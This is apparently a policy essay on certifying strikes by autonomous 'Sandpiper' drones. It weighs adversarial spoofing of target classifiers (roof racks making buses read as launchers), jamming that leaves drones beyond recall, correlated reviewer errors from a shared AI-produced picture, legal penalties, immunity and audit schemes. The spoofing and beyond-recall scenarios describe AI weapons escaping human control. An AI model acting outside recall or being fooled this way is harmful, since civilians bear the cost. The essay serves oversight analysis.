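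Some attacks leave no time for certification. Beyer's bill exempts missile defence, and the directive largely exempts it from senior review. An attack on a column of tanks that will leave the area in five minutes is a harder case. An official could approve a class of such attacks in advance, but the broader the class, the less the official could truthfully certify about any one attack.

### An enemy who studies the tests

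HealthSouth's accountants hid false entries where the auditors would not look. An enemy army has more people to look for gaps in the checks, and more to lose if it fails.

The 1% error rate applies only if nobody is trying to make civilian vehicles look military. Suppose the enemy learns that a certain roof rack makes the software classify a bus as a missile launcher, and fits that rack to 20 buses. The drones might misidentify all 20, even though their software has not changed since the tests.

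Kelly's bill would require an independent team to attack each weapon with jamming, false signals and other tricks before units could use it. The Pentagon would have to retest it after a significant change in the software or the operating environment. The official could add a rule for that night, such as stopping the attack if the drones report 60 military vehicles where the intelligence officer counted 30. With these measures, the certificate could truthfully state that the team had tried six kinds of deception and the drones had resisted five, but nobody could certify that the enemy had not found another kind.

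Jamming creates a harder choice. Under Schiff's bill, a drone that loses contact may attack only targets that an authorised person has already selected. The Sandpipers select their own targets, so an enemy could protect its vehicles by cutting the link. Deveraux notes that the Pentagon's existing limits burden units that have to fight with poor communications. But if the drones may continue without a link, the official has to sign for up to six hours in which nobody can call them back.

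### No investors and no lawsuits

Ardley's certificates are public, and its investors have money at stake. They can sell their shares, sue the officers or hire someone to count the trucks leaving the warehouse. The Sandpiper order is classified, and the people it harms may never learn which weapon hit them.

They would also have trouble getting a court to hear their case. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government had linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, saying the government was wrong. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide the question, because it considered the justification for a military attack a matter for the president and Congress.

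People with security clearances can provide some of this scrutiny instead. Kelly's bill would require classified briefings on incidents and corrections for the congressional defence committees at least twice a year. Gillibrand's bill would require notice 15 days before the military first deployed a new category of high-risk AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The Pentagon could also publish delayed totals, such as 400 orders, 12 strikes on the wrong target and three false sub-certifications. Outsiders could then see whether the certificates were becoming more reliable without learning about any one attack.

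This is still a weak substitute. The committees depend on what the Pentagon tells them, and their members lose no money if they don't read it.

### Five signatures and one picture

Suppose each of the five people who sign sub-certifications misses 20% of the flaws in an order. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same flaw is

0.2^5 = 0.00032

or 0.032%, about one flaw in 3,100. An official who saw that figure would sign with some confidence.

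But all five may have worked from the same AI-produced picture of the area. The intelligence officer summarised it, the lawyer used it to judge the risk to civilians, and the testers chose their conditions to resemble it. The software team loaded its coordinates, and the operators planned around it. If the AI labelled a refugee convoy as a supply column, all five may lack any evidence that contradicts the label. In the worst case, they all miss the same flaws, and the five checks together miss 20%, the same as one check alone.

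Most cases will fall somewhere between these two. Let *c* be the share of flaws that the shared picture hides from everybody, and *m* the chance that one person misses any other flaw. Each person still misses 20% overall, so

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m* = 0.2

and the chance that all five miss a flaw is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*^5

The last column of the table adds a sixth check that also misses 20% of flaws but uses a separate source.

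| Flaws that the shared picture hides from everybody | Flaws that all five checks miss | Flaws missed after a sixth, separate check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 0.21% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% |

If only one flaw in 100 doesn't show in the picture, the five checks together miss 32 times as many flaws as they would if they were independent. A sixth signature based on the same picture would reduce the share of flaws missed only from 1.03% to about 1%.

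The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade involved a shared error of this kind. Cummings's essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) attributes the bombing partly to faulty maps and a review process that failed to catch the mistake. Military databases still placed the embassy at its old address, so checking them did not reveal the error.

Separate information also has to reach the person who decides. Cummings describes how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had let the helicopters into the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was speaking to the fighter pilots, did not know this.

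Beyer's bill addresses shared errors. For five years, commanders or operators would have to verify each target with a second source or with data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This would be a useful safeguard, but the wording doesn't ensure that the check is independent. An analyst's note based on the AI's picture might qualify, while a second AI system using a different radar might not, even though it would be more independent. The rule would work better if it required information that the planning system had never used, such as a report from a patrol that can see the road. The verification requirement would also be hard to apply to drones that find their own targets for six hours, because somebody would have to verify each target during the attack.

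### What a false certificate would cost the signer

Clause 1 of the draft may have the most legal force, though it looks like a formality. An official who signs "I have read this order" without reading it has knowingly made a false statement, which goes beyond carelessness.

For a military officer, this could be a crime under Article 107 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers false official statements. Prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the statement was false and intended to deceive. An officer who read everything but ignored an obvious gap might instead be charged with dereliction of duty under Article 92. For a civilian, the main law is 18 U.S.C. 1001, which punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a federal matter. No general criminal law covers a civilian official who is merely careless.

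| Signer and offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Military officer, false statement | Knowledge and intent to deceive | 5 years |
| Military officer, dereliction through neglect | Careless failure to perform a duty | 3 months, or 18 months if it causes death or grievous injury |
| Civilian official, false statement | Knowing and wilful falsehood | 5 years |
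| Chief executive, Section 906 | Wilful certification of a report known to be false | 20 years |

A chief executive who lies about stock can therefore face a sentence four times as long as an official who lies about the evidence for a strike. These penalties cover only the false statement. An official who knew the drones would attack civilians could also face charges of murder or a war crime.

The law is weakest if the president signs. In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Approving a strike is an official act, and the Court did not settle which kind of immunity covers military orders. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team 6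 to assassinate a political rival would be immune.

This immunity does not extend to subordinates, so prosecutors could charge a defence secretary or general who signed as the approving official. But the president could pardon that person. In 2019 President Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, an Army officer convicted of murdering two Afghan men. The penalties in the table would do little to deter a signer who expected a pardon. If the official refused to sign, the president could still order the attack, though a certificate law could require a written explanation to Congress.

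### What an official could lose

Section 304 requires executives to return pay they should never have received. Officials don't earn a bonus for approving a strike, but the Pentagon can remove their authority.

Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The Navy removes her from command because she remains responsible for the ship. Like Section 304, this penalty does not depend on the leader's own misconduct. A similar rule could suspend an official's power to approve autonomous attacks whenever a failed control or a subordinate's misconduct led to a strike on civilians.

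Deveraux wants an investigation after every unexpected result, but points out that an incident does not necessarily require the Army to fire the commander or the operator. A temporary suspension would fit that view. Permanent removal after every accident would give staff a strong reason to record accidents as successes.

Suppliers do have money to return. Cummings criticizes the United States for protecting weapon makers from liability for battlefield accidents and wants that protection ended, especially for autonomous weapons. A less drastic step would be to withhold $20 million of a $200 million contract until investigators have reviewed the first year of strikes.

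### An auditor inside the government

Kelly's bill contains the closest match to an auditor's attestation. The director of operational testing would have to certify that a weapon was reliable and left people responsible for the use of force. But the requirement covers only weapons that can attack "without human supervision", so if one operator watched all 40 on a screen, the Pentagon might argue that the Sandpipers didn't need a certificate.

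The director is also less independent than Ardley's auditor, because the president can dismiss the director and the defence secretary controls the office's staff. Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a company's officers from coercing or misleading its auditor. A military version of this rule would be at least as important, because the testers and the people they test ultimately work for the same secretary.

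Certifying the weapon would not check the individual orders. The Pentagon's inspector general could draw 30 completed orders at random each quarter, replay the drones' records and compare the sub-certifications with later images. The inspectors should include successful attacks, because if the software officer signed for 40 drones but checked only ten, the control failed even if every strike hit a tank.

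### Sound orders refused and faults left unfound

Heavy penalties could make officials too cautious. Suppose approving a flawed order costs the official *L* times as much as approving a sound one earns. An official who considers only these personal consequences will sign when the chance that the order is sound is greater than

*L*/(*L* + 1)

If a flawed strike does ten times as much harm as a sound one does good, the official ought to sign when more than about 91% sure that the strike is sound. If the threat of prison raises *L* from 10 to 50 for the official, the threshold rises to 98%. The official would then refuse to sign orders that are 95% likely to be sound, although they would be worth approving.

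Refusing can also lead to deaths. If the official rejects the Sandpipers, the general may use artillery instead. Filler argues that a commander who avoids AI that could reduce civilian harm is not innocent of the harm that follows. Beyer's bill would require a report within a year on how much its rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. That would help, though each delay could mean either that the law was doing harm or that it was working.

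The law should probably punish officials for lying or failing to look, but not for honest mistakes. An official who read the papers, questioned the dozen facts and wrote down the remaining doubts would be safe from prosecution even if a drone hit a bus. Officials would have to trust investigators to recognize an honest mistake, which may be hard after a strike that has killed children.

Penalties can also discourage people from looking for problems. They seem to have done so at companies, where reporting weak controls before a restatement brought no visible protection. Schiff's bill could have the same effect, because in a review of systems already in use, the defence secretary would have to stop using any system that he or she could not attest was in compliance. (The same clause also provides for any justification for continuing to use it, which is hard to reconcile with stopping.) A programme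 manager who suspected a fault in the Sandpiper would know that reporting it could ground every Sandpiper in the middle of a war.

Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, though not for crimes or accidents. Kelly's bill would similarly let operators report concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal. Congress could extend that protection to officials who report a fault before it causes harm, but not to those who signed despite knowing of one.

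A certificate might also do harm even if every statement in it is true. Filler warns that AI can become a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a technical process authorised the violence and that they did not choose it. An official with five signatures and a page of test results could easily feel that the experts had already decided. To counter this, the form could require the official to write by hand, in a blank space, how the attack is most likely to kill civilians and why it is still worth approving. An official who couldn't do so by half past midnight would have a good reason not to sign. Filler's test is whether commanders can explain when a system is reliable and when it is not.
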